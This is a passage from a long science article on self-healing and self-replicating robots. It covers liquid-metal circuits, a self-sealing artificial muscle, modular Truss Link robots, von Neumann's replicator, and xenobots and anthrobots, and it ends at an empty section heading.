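The sheet is silicone rubber, and up to half its volume is droplets of a gallium-indium alloy that is liquid at room temperature. The droplets are about 50 micrometres across, roughly the width of a hair. Each has an insulating oxide skin, and rubber separates most of them, so at first the sheet does not conduct electricity. To make a wire, the researchers draw a line on the sheet with a hard stylus. The pressure bursts the droplets under the line, and they merge into a conducting path.

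A blade or hole punch that cuts through a wire also bursts the droplets along the edge of the cut, as the stylus does. These droplets connect with one another and with the broken ends of the wire, so the current flows around the damage. The exposed metal quickly grows a new oxide skin, which keeps it from running out. In one demonstration, a digital timer kept counting while the researchers cut and tore the sheet and removed pieces of it, although the timer needed all four of its wires to conduct continuously.

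A round hole can even make the wire conduct better. If a punch removes a disc 10 millimetres wide from the middle of a wire, the current that used to cross those 10 millimetres in a straight line splits and follows both halves of the rim, each 15.7 millimetres long. Two equal paths side by side have half the resistance of one, so together they have the same resistance as 7.9 millimetres of wire, assuming that a millimetre of the new path conducts as well as a millimetre of the old one. A narrow slit raises the resistance because it lengthens the current's path but removes almost none of the wire's length. In the tests, three punched holes lowered one wire's resistance, while four cuts raised another's by less than one ohm.

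Markvicka and colleagues also used the sheet to wire a small four-legged robot. Each leg bent when an electric current heated a metal wire inside it. The researchers punched out more than half the width of a line that carried power to the legs, and the robot kept walking with no visible change in gait. If the resistance had risen by about five ohms, the damaged wiring would have heated up instead of the leg, and the leg would have stopped moving.

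Since pressure creates new wires, an accidental knock might connect two wires that should stay apart. A one-millimetre layer of plain rubber prevented this when people walked over the wiring of a digital clock, taking 31 steps in ten kinds of footwear.

The material needs no sensor, heater or program, because the damage supplies the pressure that makes the new electrical path. Majidi said in Physics World's *Self healing composite could make resilient robot skin* that the material cannot repair itself mechanically, and that the team wanted to develop one that could heal both electrically and mechanically. Holes in the sheet stay open, and cuts can still tear further. Damage also uses up the intact droplets in the affected area. The sheet has far more droplets than an earlier system of liquid-metal capsules in a rigid material, which lost its connection briefly after damage and could heal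 only once.

*Self-healing liquid metal composite for reconfigurable and recyclable soft electronics* (2021) describes a related material with a plasticiser, an additive that softens it. People can recycle the material and its metal at the end of the device's life.

### Skins that detect a cut

Unlike a cut in most circuits, a cut in the liquid-metal sheet can create a connection as well as break one. Markvicka, Majidi and colleagues (2019) used this effect to make an electronic skin that detects and locates damage.

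In a simple version of such a skin, two wires run side by side with non-conducting sheet between them. A small voltage across the wires normally produces no current. If a knife cuts through both, the droplets along the cut burst and connect the wires, so current flows between them. In a skin with many parallel wires, the connected pair shows roughly where the cut is. The wires can keep carrying signals because the current in each one flows around the cut.

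An optical skin can detect a cut using a transparent rubber fibre that guides light from a lamp at one end to a sensor at the other. A cut lets some of the light escape, so the sensor receives less. If the fibre is made of self-healing material, the signal can recover as the cut closes.

The two wires in the electronic skin remain connected after the first cut, so a second cut between them would be hard to detect. The skin needs a way to remove the connection when it is no longer needed.

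### A muscle that detects and seals a puncture

Krings, McManigal and Markvicka (2025), in *Intelligent Self-Healing Artificial Muscle*, found a way to do this and used the same connection to heal the wound. Their muscle, built at the University of Nebraska-Lincoln, has three layers. The top layer is soft silicone with a row of chambers that fill with water. The middle layer is a stiffer rubber that melts when hot enough. Since the top layer stretches and the middle layer does not, the muscle bends when the chambers fill. The bottom layer is a liquid-metal skin with four parallel wires.

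The researchers filled the muscle with red water and stabbed it with a knife. The repair then went through five steps:

1. **Detection.** The knife connected the second, third and fourth wires, which showed where the puncture was.
2. **Release of pressure.** The muscle emptied, so that water no longer pushed through the hole.
3. **Healing.** A current of half an ampere flowed between the second and third wires for about two minutes. It heated the surface of the skin at the puncture to more than 210 °C, and the layer above melted and sealed the hole.
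4. **Reset.** A stronger current destroyed the new connection between those two wires. The same treatment then separated the third and fourth.
5. **Return to work.** The muscle filled again without leaking. The researchers had already refilled it before they reset the second pair of wires.

The new connection formed at the puncture acts as a heater, so no separate heater has to be moved there. Most of the heat is produced at the puncture because the connection has a much higher resistance than the wires leading to it, and heating power equals the current squared times the resistance. If the connection had a resistance of 20 ohms and the wires only 2, a current of half an ampere would produce 5 watts at the puncture and 0.5 watts in the wires.

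The reset uses a current large enough to drag metal atoms along with it until a gap opens, an effect called electromigration. The metal and rubber also expand by different amounts as they heat, which helps break the path. The break occurs where the resistance is highest, normally at the wound. The researchers made each monitoring wire from five lines drawn side by side, because wider wires can carry more current before they fail. But a very large wound might create a path as wide as the wires, and the reset could then destroy a wire instead.

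In separate tests, the skin went through six rounds of damage and reset with pressure and six with cuts. The complete muscle was shown healing in one demonstration. Krings and colleagues do not yet know how many times it can heal or how its performance changes with repeated punctures.

Krings and colleagues say that the whole process needs no manual intervention. The muscle has a built-in detector and heater, but something else has to empty it, choose the current and determine when the hole has closed. They do not describe an onboard controller for these tasks, and in their tests of the skin, a programmable laboratory power supply provided the current. A small computer could probably control the process and a battery could probably power it, since the steps are simple and always come in the same order.

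The University of Nebraska–Lincoln's own article, *Husker engineers advance work on intelligent, self-healing technology*, compares the muscle to human and plant skin, which can also detect injuries and heal. The muscle heals quite differently, by melting an existing layer rather than making new material.

### A tendon that melts and sets

Soft rubber is too weak for the main tendon of a jumping robot. In 2019 engineers at the University of Tokyo built a life-sized leg whose Achilles tendon is a cable with a metal "fuse", which is meant to fail before any other part does.

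*These Terminator-esque Liquid Metal Robot Tendons Heal Themselves* describes a self-healing fuse for robot tendons. The fuse has two strong halves joined by springs and magnets. An alloy with a low melting point fills the cavity between the halves and holds them together. If the load is too heavy, the alloy breaks, but the springs and magnets keep the halves connected. An electric heater then melts the alloy, which sets again as a single piece. The robot can return to work after about 30 minutes.

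Healed metal tendons have generally been weak because an oxide film forms on the broken surfaces and keeps the molten metal from joining properly. A 2025 paper in *Advanced Intelligent Systems* describes a robot that breaks up this film by using one of its own motors to slosh the molten alloy about, as Dam (2026) reports in *How Self-healing Materials Could Make Robots More Resilient*. The alloy contains bismuth, lead, tin, cadmium and indium, and melts at 47 °C.

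In bench tests, sloshing made the healed tendon much stronger, able to hold tens of kilograms. In a test with a one-legged robot, the impact of a landing broke the tendon. The robot healed it and then did 13 squats without breaking it again. According to Dam, this was the first time a life-sized legged robot had actively healed itself in this way. Thirteen squats are too few to show how long the repair would last, and a squat is gentler than the landing that broke the tendon. The low melting point saves energy during healing, but the tendon might soften during use in a hot place.

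Here the robot's own movement improves the contact between the broken surfaces, which the Brussels researchers had to do by hand. A leg that could not move would heal less well. The fuse also makes diagnosis easy, because the designers chose where it would break. It does not help if another part breaks, such as a bone or a motor.

### What each repair needs

These systems differ in how much of the work they do themselves:

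| System | What detects the damage | What supplies heat or pressure | What the repair uses up |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tadakuma's vessels | Nothing has to; the wound opens a vessel | No heater; the liquid flows out and hardens | Stored liquid |
| Brussels gripper, 2017 | The researchers, who made the cut | An oven or another outside heater | Energy for heating |
| Brussels hand, 2020 | The researchers, who made the cut | Contact between the faces, with no heating | Free bonding groups, if contact comes late |
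| Liquid-metal wiring | Nothing has to; the damage bursts the droplets | The object that does the damage | Intact droplets near the wound |
| Nebraska muscle | Its electronic skin | An electric current through the wound | Electricity, and possibly the skin's capacity to reset |
| Metal tendon | The break is always at the fuse | A heater, springs and magnets, and later the robot's own movement | Electricity and working time |

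The liquid-metal wiring responds instantly because its droplets burst only where it is cut, so the robot doesn't have to locate the damage first. The walking robots that searched for a missing leg needed minutes to find the fault. A robot does have to detect damage when healing requires heat. It cannot keep its whole body hot in case it is cut, because the material that has to melt or loosen for healing also has to bear loads the rest of the time.

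Of these systems, only Tadakuma's vessels and living skin grown on a robot can replace material the robot has lost.

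## Can a machine grow by absorbing parts of other machines?

A robot without stored healing liquid or living cells can still gain material by taking it from other machines. Wyder and colleagues call this "robot metabolism" and describe their bar-shaped modules as robots that grow by "consuming" one another. The robots grow by joining ready-made parts, an idea that dates from the 1940s, when it was applied to copying rather than growth.

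### Copying from ready-made parts

The mathematician John von Neumann wanted to know whether a machine could build another machine as complicated as itself. A machine tool is more complicated than the things it makes, but living things have offspring at least as complicated as they are. In lectures from 1948 and 1949, published in *Theory of Self-Reproducing Automata* (1966), he imagined a machine floating among an unlimited supply of loose parts of about a dozen kinds, such as rigid girders, muscles that contract, and devices that weld or cut a joint.

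The machine has three units and a tape that describes all three. The constructor builds whatever a tape describes. The copier duplicates a tape without carrying out its instructions. The controller runs the copier to make two copies of the tape, then runs the constructor, which uses up one copy to build a new constructor, copier and controller. The controller then attaches the other copy to the new machine and releases it.

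A machine that contains a complete plan of itself would seem to need a plan of the plan, and so on without end. Von Neumann's machine avoids this by using the same tape twice, once as instructions to follow and once as an object to copy. Freitas and Merkle (2004), in *Kinematic Self-Replicating Machines*, note that nobody built the machine or even finished designing it. Von Neumann also put off the problem of energy, which he thought he might solve by adding a battery to the list of parts.

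He warned that the result would depend on the choice of parts. If each part is already as capable as a living organism, he said, "one has defined the whole problem away". He guessed that a machine would need millions of suitably simple parts to build its equal.

The robot in Zykov, Mytilinaios and Adams's *Self-reproducing machines* (2005) was a tower of only four cubes, each about 10 centimetres wide. It came from Hod Lipson's laboratory, then at Cornell. Every cube could swivel along a diagonal and contained a motor, electromagnets and the complete copying program. Cornell's *Researchers build a robot that can reproduce* (2005) describes how the tower bent over and set its top cube on the table. The other three cubes then picked up new cubes from "feeding stations" and added them to the first. A tower cannot reach over another of the same height, so the unfinished copy helped by standing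 itself up. Live Science's *New Robots Clone Themselves* reports that the copying took two and a half minutes.

The tower drew power from contacts in the table, and the researchers supplied the new cubes. Lipson regarded self-replication as a matter of degree that depends on the surroundings. He and a colleague gave the example of rabbits, which replicate well in a forest and very badly in deep space. So needing a supply of cubes doesn't disqualify the tower. But von Neumann's machine had to build its working units from simple parts and copy its tape, whereas the tower needed only four parts because people had already put a motor and program inside each cube.

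### From separate links to a walking robot

Wyder, Lipson and colleagues set two conditions for robot metabolism. First, a robot must grow by its own physical abilities, with active help only from robots made of the same components. Second, its surroundings may provide only energy, robots and robot parts, with no new types of component.

These conditions rule out a factory arm that fits a new part, but they allow a person to decide where the robot goes. In all the physical experiments, a person steered the links from a keyboard by sending commands to chosen links or starting prewritten sequences of movements.

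The module, called a Truss Link, weighs 280 grams and can lengthen from 28 to 43 centimetres. Each tip holds a magnetic ball that turns freely, so it can attract another ball from almost any angle. To detach, the link contracts fully, which pulls the ball back inside its shell. A spring pushes the ball out again when the link extends. A link also contains two motors, batteries and a small computer with a wireless connection, but no camera or motion sensor.

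The robot grew in four steps as it moved down a sloping course 3.9 metres long:

1. Three links joined at one point to form a star, and three others formed a triangle.
2. The triangle joined the star to make a flat diamond with a tail.
3. The diamond crawled off a ledge, leaned against a cylinder and folded up until its tail met its tip. This made a tetrahedron, a pyramid with four triangular faces.
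4. The pyramid picked up a seventh link and used it as a walking stick.

Most of these steps added an ability. A single link can only crawl forwards and backwards, while a triangle can steer round an obstacle. The diamond can cross a ledge 25 millimetres high, and the pyramid can topple onto obstacles that the flat shapes can't climb.

The third step needed the ledge because the links of a flat robot can push only along the ground. In a later paper, Wyder, Bae and colleagues (2025), in *Exploring environment exploitation for self-reconfiguration in modular robotics*, calculate the total force needed to raise the middle of a flattened pyramid:

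*F* = *mg* / sin *α*

Here *mg* is the weight to lift and *α* is the angle at which the links already slope upwards. To lift a weight of 10 newtons, the links must push with 20 newtons if they slope at 30°, about 115 newtons at 5° and about 570 newtons at 1°. At 0° no force is enough. A ledge or a mound tilts the links by the first few degrees, after which the motors can lift the weight.

Finding suitable surroundings took a lot of human work. Over 37 attempts, the team moved and tilted the cylinder and flattened the carpet, while the operator learned to control the loosely attached tail. The first pyramid formed on the sixth attempt after the last adjustment.

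An existing pyramid can help form others. In another experiment, a pyramid with a walking stick stood on a platform with a narrow opening. A triangle and a star crawled underneath and joined at one point. The pyramid lowered its stick through the opening, attached it to that point and lifted. The star's two free links then shuffled across to the other corners of the triangle, completing a second pyramid. The magnets could not hold the new robot's whole weight, so the first robot had to brace its stick against the edge of the opening.

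This kind of help satisfies the first condition because the helper is made of the same links. But the help was not reliable. The team tried different arrangements over 61 trials, and after the last change, three of ten attempts produced a pyramid. Common causes of failure were operator mistakes, low batteries and lost wireless connections.

### Does each new part make the robot faster?

Columbia Engineering's *Robots that Grow by Consuming Other Robots* reports that the walking stick raised the pyramid's downhill speed by more than 66.5%. The figure is right, but the robot doesn't take longer steps. Wyder and colleagues measured the distance that each shape covered in one cycle of movement on a 10° slope, in body lengths. Converted to centimetres, their results are:

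| Shape | Links | Distance per cycle (cm) | Time per cycle (s) | Speed (cm per minute) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single link | 1 | 5.8 | 36 | 9.7 |
| Triangle | 3 | 1.4 | 36 | 2.3 |
| Pyramid | 6 | 6.6 | 36 | 10.9 |
| Pyramid with walking stick | 7 | 4.8 | 16 | 18.2 |

With the stick, the pyramid covers only 0.74 times the earlier distance per cycle, a drop of 26%, but it completes 36/16 = 2.25 cycles in the time one used to take. Its speed is therefore 2.25 × 0.74 = 1.665 times what it was, a gain of 66.5%.

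The faster robot is also much less consistent. The standard deviation of its distance per cycle was about three-quarters of the average, compared with about 2% for the plain pyramid, because it tends to turn away from the downhill direction. A program that corrected its course might fix this, but the robot ran a fixed sequence of movements.

404 Media's *Pentagon Funded Experiment Develops Robots that Change by 'Consuming' Other Robots* says the robot moves faster with each piece it consumes. The triangle, however, crawls at less than a quarter of the speed of a single link. It gains the ability to steer, but its extra weight and the angles of its links slow it down.

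### Could the links grow without an operator?

To estimate how likely shapes are to form without a person steering the links, Wyder and colleagues ran 2,000 simulations of 20 minutes each, in which the links started in random positions and received random commands. A diamond with a tail formed in 44.3% of the runs. A triangle and a star existed at the same time in only 9.2%, so most of the diamonds must have formed in some way other than a triangle joining a star. No run produced a pyramid.

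Even the 44.3% is a generous figure for growth. The links started in the same part of the course as in the physical experiment, a starting position that favoured the diamond, and a shape counted if it formed at any point in a run, even if it later fell apart.

The team nevertheless concluded that more runs and more time would have produced a pyramid, since a person had managed to make one. On this reasoning, links could grow by themselves even if they moved at random. The person's success at the keyboard does show that some sequence of commands produces a pyramid. A random program might eventually generate that sequence, but the simulations suggest that it would take a long time.

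If a pyramid had a probability *p* of forming in each run, the chance of seeing none in 2,000 runs would be (1 − *p*)²⁰⁰⁰, which falls to 5% when *p* is about 0.15%. The true rate is therefore probably no higher than one run in 670, and it could be far lower. Even at one in 670, the links would have to move randomly for more than 220 hours on average to form one pyramid. According to Wyder and colleagues, a link's battery lasts 40 minutes, so somebody would have to recharge the links more than 300 times. Unaided growth is therefore possible in principle, but these links would need a controller that can sense their positions and choose useful movements.

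### Falls and dead links

Wyder and colleagues also sent a star and a diamond off the ledge they used to test the triangle. The triangle usually held together, because each of its links is attached at both ends. The star is weaker, and in one test all three of its links separated on landing. They rolled to a stop close together, and the operator rejoined them about three minutes later. A diamond split into a triangle and a star, with the star on top. The star took several minutes to crawl off and reattach itself.

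Other attempts failed because links flew down the ramp or rolled out of reach, and the team does not report a success rate. The tests also did not involve a broken link, since the researchers kept the drop low to avoid damage.

Replacing the dead walking stick, described earlier, depended on each link being programmed to contract fully, and so detach, when its battery runs low. Wyder and colleagues compare this to the programmed death of cells in an animal. The link needs enough power left for this movement, because its magnets hold unless a motor retracts them. If a link's motors jammed or its power failed suddenly, it would presumably stay attached, and the robot would have to drag it along or tear it off. The pyramid also needed the sloping ground to pick up the replacement.

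### Releasing a copy

Lipson's group returned to copying in October 2026 with Zhang, Liu and colleagues' *Robotic Budding*. Each module consists of two hollow triangles with two motorised joints between them, and has its own battery, computer and magnets. Three modules form a robot called a trilobite, and five form one called a seal. The parent robot walks up to loose modules one at a time, which attach to it magnetically. Once it has collected enough, the new modules fold into a second robot, and the two bodies move against each other until the magnets between them separate.

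The team calls this budding, because the parent keeps its original body. To distinguish budding from splitting in half, the researchers track where the modules end up:

*σ* = (original modules in the parent + new modules in the offspring) / 2*n*

Here *n* is the number of modules in one robot. For both the trilobite and the seal, *σ* = 1. The 2005 cube tower began its copy with one of its own cubes. If it replaced that cube with a new one and gave up no others, its score would be (3 + 3) / 8 = 0.75.

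A person steered the parent to every module and judged by eye whether the magnets had connected. Zhang and colleagues report one successful demonstration for each body shape and have not tested whether an offspring can copy itself. It has the same hardware as its parent, so it probably could with the same help. The frog-cell xenobots also make copies by gathering loose parts, but those parts are alive.

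### Is this metabolism?

In biology, metabolism is the chemistry by which an organism breaks down what it takes in, extracts energy and builds its own substance. A robot made of Truss Links does none of this. A link that joins it keeps the same motors, shell and batteries, and can later detach and crawl away. When a triangle and a star join, each contributes three intact links, so it isn't clear which absorbed the other.

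The robot gains little energy from its "food". A new link brings charged batteries, but the connectors carry no power, so those batteries can run only the new link's own motors. The other links' batteries keep draining. To renew its whole energy supply, the robot would have to replace every link, and someone would still have to charge the replacements. An animal, by contrast, can use the energy from a meal throughout its body.

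Wyder and colleagues use the word "metabolism" because organisms are open systems that absorb material from their surroundings and expel waste. Their robot is open in this sense when it picks up a loose link or drops a dead one. In Columbia Engineering's article, Lipson compares the links to amino acids, the small molecules that make up proteins and that living things reuse from one another.

This comparison has some merit, because living bodies also depend on some ready-made parts. When an animal digests protein, it breaks the protein into amino acids and builds many of them, unchanged, into its own proteins. Humans cannot make nine of the 20 standard amino acids and have to get them from food.

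But amino acids can't do the work of a body until cells assemble them into the proteins that move muscles, digest food and build more proteins. A Truss Link can crawl before it joins anything, because people have fitted it with motors, batteries and a computer. The links therefore arrive with most of the abilities that the robot is supposed to gain by growing, which is the problem von Neumann warned about.

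Wyder and colleagues hope to develop microscopic modules and build single robots from millions of them. That would match von Neumann's guess about the number of parts. But the robots would come closer to metabolism only if each module also did much less by itself, so that the robot had to make its own motors and batteries instead of finding them.

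## Why do xenobots and biohybrid robots heal?

Living cells make their own motors. A skin cell from a frog embryo can grow many tiny beating hairs, called cilia, from proteins it assembles itself, and power them with yolk left over from the egg. Such cells can also close their own wounds, but may not restore the shape the robot's engineers wanted.

### Carving robots from frog cells

Xenobots are named after *Xenopus laevis*, the African clawed frog. *A scalable pipeline for designing reconfigurable organisms* (2020) describes how Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues built the first ones from designs found by a computer. The team included Josh Bongard, who had worked on the self-modelling robot of 2006.

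An evolutionary algorithm started with random arrangements of small blocks, some passive like skin and others able to contract like heart muscle. It simulated each arrangement for ten seconds and measured how far it travelled. It replaced the poorer designs with randomly altered copies of the better ones, then repeated the process. The team ran the search 100 times from different starting points.

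The researchers could not control when each muscle cell would contract, so they kept only designs that still moved well when the timing varied at random. They also rejected shapes with small notches, because clumps of embryonic cells tend to close small gaps. This tendency helps xenobots heal, but it also limits the shapes that engineers can give them.

To build a design, the team took stem cells from early frog embryos, separated them and let them clump together. They carved the clump by hand with fine forceps and a hot wire 13 micrometres thick, and embedded young heart cells where the design had muscle. The finished xenobots could move around in a dish for days or weeks without food. Six copies of one design tended to travel in the predicted direction, and they moved a much shorter distance when the team turned them upside down.

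These xenobots also closed cuts by themselves, although the algorithm had selected them only for movement. Building them depends on healing, since carving wounds the tissue. A later study, *Kinematic self-replication in reconfigurable organisms* (Kriegman, Blackiston and colleagues, 2021), reports that carved tissue healed for an hour and then kept its new shape for the rest of its life, without growing back what the researchers had removed. A xenobot that lost a piece by accident would presumably keep its damaged shape too.

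### How a cut closes

In 2021 Blackiston and his colleagues described xenobots that need no carving. The researchers removed a small patch of future skin from a frog embryo and left it in salt water. Science News' *Frog skin cells turned themselves into living machines* reports that the cells organised themselves into a ball, which began to swim with its cilia about three days later. The patch curls into a bowl and then closes over, much as a wound would. A typical ball contains about 3,000 cells and lives for 10 to 14 days. When its yolk runs out, it sheds cells and falls apart.

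The team tested healing by cutting xenobots about halfway through. According to the review *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics*, nearby cells moved towards the wound while its edges contracted. The wounds closed completely within 15 minutes, the xenobots became round again, and none died of the injury.

Sheets of cells, such as skin, close wounds in two main ways. Cells around the hole can form a ring of protein filaments that tightens like a drawstring. They can also crawl into the gap by stretching out thin extensions, gripping the surface and pulling themselves forward. When the edges meet, proteins on the cells' surfaces bind them together.

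Any cell the blade cuts open must also reseal its membrane or die. Researchers have found such repair in single cells of fungi, amoebae and animals, according to *Microfluidic guillotine reveals multiple timescales and mechanical modes of wound response*, a study of a single-celled organism.

Fifteen minutes is too short for the tissue to grow many new cells, so a xenobot must close its wound mostly by rearranging the cells it has. The cells themselves supply the force to close it, whereas the researchers in Brussels had to press the halves of their rubber strips together by hand.

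The xenobots' makers disagree about how much this healing involves. *Biological Robots* (Blackiston, Kriegman and colleagues, 2023) is a joint essay with separate contributions, and in his, Kriegman writes that the healing is consistent with "blindly adhering bundles of sticky particles". Michael Levin, the group's developmental biologist, regards cells as problem-solvers with preferred states.

The test on round xenobots cannot show whether the cells have any record of a target form, because a clump of sticky cells tends to become a ball anyway. Surface tension pulls it into shape, as it does a drop of water. The carved xenobots are a harder case for Kriegman's explanation because they kept shapes that were not round, though tissue might hold such a shape simply because it has become firm. A better test would be to squash a carved xenobot out of shape and see whether it returned to its carved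 form or settled into a new one.

### Robots that grow from human cells

Healing of this kind does not require embryonic cells. Anthrobots, which *Motile Living Biobots Self-Construct from Adult Human Somatic Progenitor Seed Cells* introduced in 2023, grow from cells that line the adult human windpipe. The cells multiply for two weeks in a gel and form balls with cilia on the inside. When researchers dissolve the gel, the balls turn inside out, and the cilia can drive them through liquid. The Wyss Institute's *Scientists build tiny biological robots from human cells* reports that anthrobots take shape without tweezers or scalpels and usually survive for 45 to 60 days.

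No human organ looks like an anthrobot, so it was unclear what shape an injured anthrobot would return to. Gumuskaya, Davey and colleagues (2025), in *The Morphological, Behavioral, and Transcriptomic Life Cycle of Anthrobots*, damaged 23 of them with a hypodermic needle and filmed the results. Sixteen regained their original round shape, six recovered partly and one did not recover. The anthrobots flexed, and any recovery happened within about 20 minutes, with no further improvement over the next two to three days. Those split in two by the needle remained separate bodies.

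Evolution never selected anthrobots for their ability to repair themselves, so Gumuskaya and colleagues think the ability probably comes from how sheets of such cells generally behave. This would explain why the healing is fast but limited. The cells can close a hole and pull the body back into a ball, but they do not rebuild a whole anthrobot from two halves.

This ability does not prevent ageing either. Anthrobots shrink at a similar relative rate whatever their size, so larger ones last longer. Most of them visibly break down between their fourth and eighth weeks.

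Anthrobots may also help other tissue to heal. Smithsonian Magazine's *Tiny 'Robots' Made From Human Cells Show Wound-Healing Potential* describes an experiment in which researchers scratched a layer of nerve cells in a dish and placed anthrobots on the scratch. The nerve cells grew back across it within days. The researchers do not know how the anthrobots caused this, and it is not self-repair, since the anthrobots themselves were not injured.

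### Making copies from loose cells

The 2021 study by Kriegman and colleagues is best known for showing that xenobots can make more xenobots. The researchers placed 12 round xenobots in a dish with about 60,000 loose frog stem cells. As the xenobots swam, they pushed some of the cells into piles. Piles of at least 50 cells could stick together and develop over five days into new balls of cells that swam. In dishes with loose cells but no xenobots, no new balls formed.

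The researchers moved the offspring to a fresh dish of loose cells to see whether they would make offspring of their own. In four of five trials, the copying stopped after one generation. In the fifth, which had the highest density of loose cells, it stopped after two. The offspring were smaller and fewer in each generation, until the piles of cells were too small to develop.

The team used another evolutionary algorithm to find a parent shape that would keep the copying going for longer. It gave each simulated group of xenobots the score

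*f* = *g* + *s*/*p*

*g* is the number of generations the group produced, *s* is the size of its largest pile when the copying stopped, and *p* is the size a pile needs to become a new xenobot. A group that produced two generations and then built a pile 74% of the required size would score 2.74. The fraction lets the algorithm improve shapes that cannot yet copy themselves, by favouring those that come closer to doing so.

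The best shape the team could build was a thick C, whose narrow mouth caught loose cells and pushed them together. Three trials with C-shaped parents produced two, three and four generations, though a fungal infection ended the two-generation trial early. These parents made larger offspring than round parents did, and larger offspring could continue the copying for longer.

But the offspring of C-shaped parents were round. The algorithm improved the first generation but didn't give later ones a design they could pass on. The process is therefore hard to compare with von Neumann's machine, which copies a tape containing its own description. Bongard writes in *Biological Robots* that a xenobot has no separate tape and machine, and that "the shape is the tape", in which case the C-shaped xenobots failed to copy their tape.

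The xenobots also needed a lot of help to reproduce. For each batch of loose cells, the researchers took tissue from 30 embryos, removed its outer layer and separated the remaining cells. They kept the dishes still and dark while the parents worked. They then moved the offspring to clean dishes, washed away leftover cells, waited five or six days for the offspring to mature, and picked the 12 largest as the next parents. Blackiston calls the copying "a fragile process" that requires the investigator to balance several conditions carefully.

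The parent xenobots only pushed cells together. The cells then stuck to one another, specialised and grew cilia without further help. A loose stem cell is the kind of ready-made part von Neumann warned about, and it is far more capable than a cube with a motor inside.

### Living muscle and skin on artificial bodies

Biohybrid robots heal only in their living parts. In 2017 Ritu Raman, Rashid Bashir and colleagues described muscle they had grown from mouse cells for small walking robots. The muscle contracts in response to light and can bend a soft, 3D-printed skeleton. The researchers damaged the muscle and treated it with a procedure modelled on healing in the body. It recovered its full function within two days, but the treatment would not repair a torn skeleton.

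Muscle can also improve without an injury. *AI-Driven Control Strategies for Biomimetic Robotics* describes a muscle actuator that gets stronger as it contracts, whereas an electric motor wears out with use. But muscle-powered robots still depend on people. Fotowat, O'Neill and colleagues (2026), in *Engineered Living Systems With Self-Organizing Neural Networks*, point out that these robots rely on synthetic scaffolds and need outside stimulation to move.

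Shoji Takeuchi's group at the University of Tokyo has put living skin on robots instead. In 2022 they covered a three-jointed robot finger with a gel of collagen, the main structural protein in skin, mixed with human cells from the skin's lower layer. The gel shrank to fit the finger, and they added cells that form the outer layer. They then cut the skin and laid a sheet of collagen over the wound. Cells grew into the sheet, and the mended skin held when the finger bent.

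The collagen sheet supplied much of the missing material, so the skin did not replace all of it. The skin also had no blood vessels and could not survive long without nutrients from outside. In 2024 the group attached living skin to a robot face by letting the gel fill small holes in the surface beneath, which anchored the skin much as ligaments do. A motor could then pull the face into a smile.

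Living skin might close a scratch on such a robot, but it cannot mend a broken motor, wire or plastic joint underneath, and the motor does not nourish the skin. The living and artificial parts move together, but neither makes or maintains the other.

### Adding nerve cells

Fotowat and colleagues wanted to see what nerve cells would do in a body they had not evolved to work in. A patch of frog skin takes half an hour to close into a ball. While the patch was still an open bowl, they placed a clump of future nerve cells inside, using the skin's healing to enclose them. The resulting "neurobots" lived for about nine or ten days without food, much like xenobots without nerve cells.

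The implanted cells became working neurons and sent out fibres, some of which reached towards the skin. No two neurobots had the same network. On average, neurobots swam in more complex patterns than ordinary xenobots. One of 47 neurobots was inactive, compared with six of 48 ordinary xenobots.

The neurons may not fully explain why neurobots swim in more complex patterns. Xenobots implanted with cells that had not become neurons also showed a rise in complexity, though not a statistically significant one. Neurobots with more nerve fibres did not reliably swim in more complex patterns. A drug that causes seizures in animals simplified the swimming of 14 of 16 ordinary xenobots, but its effect on neurobots varied. This suggests that neurons influence movement, though perhaps indirectly, since neurobots also have fewer ciliated cells for their size.

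A nervous system could in principle change how a living robot responds to damage. For example, a cut xenobot might detect the wound and stop swimming until it healed. Kriegman wrote in 2023 that xenobots had no known way of using what they sensed to guide their overall movement. Fotowat and colleagues have not yet been able to link particular nerve activity to particular movements, a first step towards showing such control in neurobots.

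### Do the cells produce the robot?

A xenobot consists entirely of living cells. These cells produce themselves, but that does not establish that the xenobot as a whole does, just as a flock of birds is not an organism merely because each bird can regrow its feathers.

Some results suggest that the cells carry out the repair regardless of which robot they belong to. The loose cells in the copying experiments were alive before any xenobot touched them. *Scale invariant robot behavior with fractals* (2021) reports that intact xenobots do not naturally stick to one another, but wounded ones can join permanently while they heal. If researchers remove the outer layer during construction, neighbouring xenobots may fuse into one large ball. In these cases, the number of robots depends on which surfaces touch.

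Other results suggest that the body matters as a whole. Fotowat and colleagues explain that some cells in a xenobot's skin beat their cilia, some secrete mucus, and others regulate the balance of salts. Together they maintain a boundary that no single cell could form.

Being part of a xenobot may also affect what cells produce. In *Basal Xenobot transcriptomics reveals changes and novel control modality*, Pai, Pio-Lopez and colleagues (2025) compared gene activity in round xenobots with that in frog embryos of the same age. Of about 28,000 gene transcripts, the molecules that cells copy from active genes, 1,962 were much more abundant in the xenobots. Part of the difference arose because xenobots are mostly skin, so the team removed transcripts typical of skin. The 537 that remained after this and other checks included some involved in metabolism, movement and responses to stress. These changes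 may have occurred because the cells no longer received signals from the rest of the embryo, rather than because of anything the xenobot did as a whole.

Growth is a better reason to think that a living robot can produce itself. Gumuskaya and colleagues followed 28 potential anthrobots. Three each grew from a single cell that divided until it had produced the whole body, nine grew by merging with others, and 16 never grew. Unlike a robot made of Truss Links, an anthrobot that grows from a single cell makes its own components, but once mature it shrinks until it falls apart.

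Xenobots have short lives too, and they live on yolk that a mother frog put into the egg. This alone doesn't show that they fail to produce themselves, since an adult mayfly doesn't eat either and is still alive. But a mayfly develops as a whole organism, whereas a xenobot is a piece that researchers cut out of one. The makers of xenobots disagree on what to call them. Levin uses "proto-organism", while Blackiston says they are not organisms by any definition.

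Engineers have not yet made a living cell from scratch, so the cells that heal these robots are existing ones that engineers have modified or rearranged. Levin stresses that the xenobots' makers added nothing to the cells and only freed them from the influence of the rest of the embryo. That is true of the round xenobots, but the 2020 team injected genetic material to suppress cilia in its muscle-driven designs. Even Craig Venter's institute, which announced a bacterium with a synthetic genome in 2010, put the new DNA into an existing cell.

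A xenobot's builders can take repair for granted because they start with cells that already produce themselves. Researchers who try to build synthetic cells often start by enclosing molecules such as enzymes in a membrane, and they have to get both repair and self-production from molecules that can do neither. According to *Microfluidic guillotine*, such research had largely neglected self-repair as of 2021.

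## What do life-based theories require beyond repair?

Maturana and Varela's definition of autopoiesis contains three conditions that a researcher can check separately to tell whether a membrane filled with enzymes produces itself or only resembles a cell. The system must produce its own components, those components must include the ones that do the producing, and the system must produce its own boundary.

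A car factory meets none of these conditions. A workshop whose lathes cut every part for new lathes would come closer because it would make its own tools, but builders would still have put up its walls.

### A test in six steps

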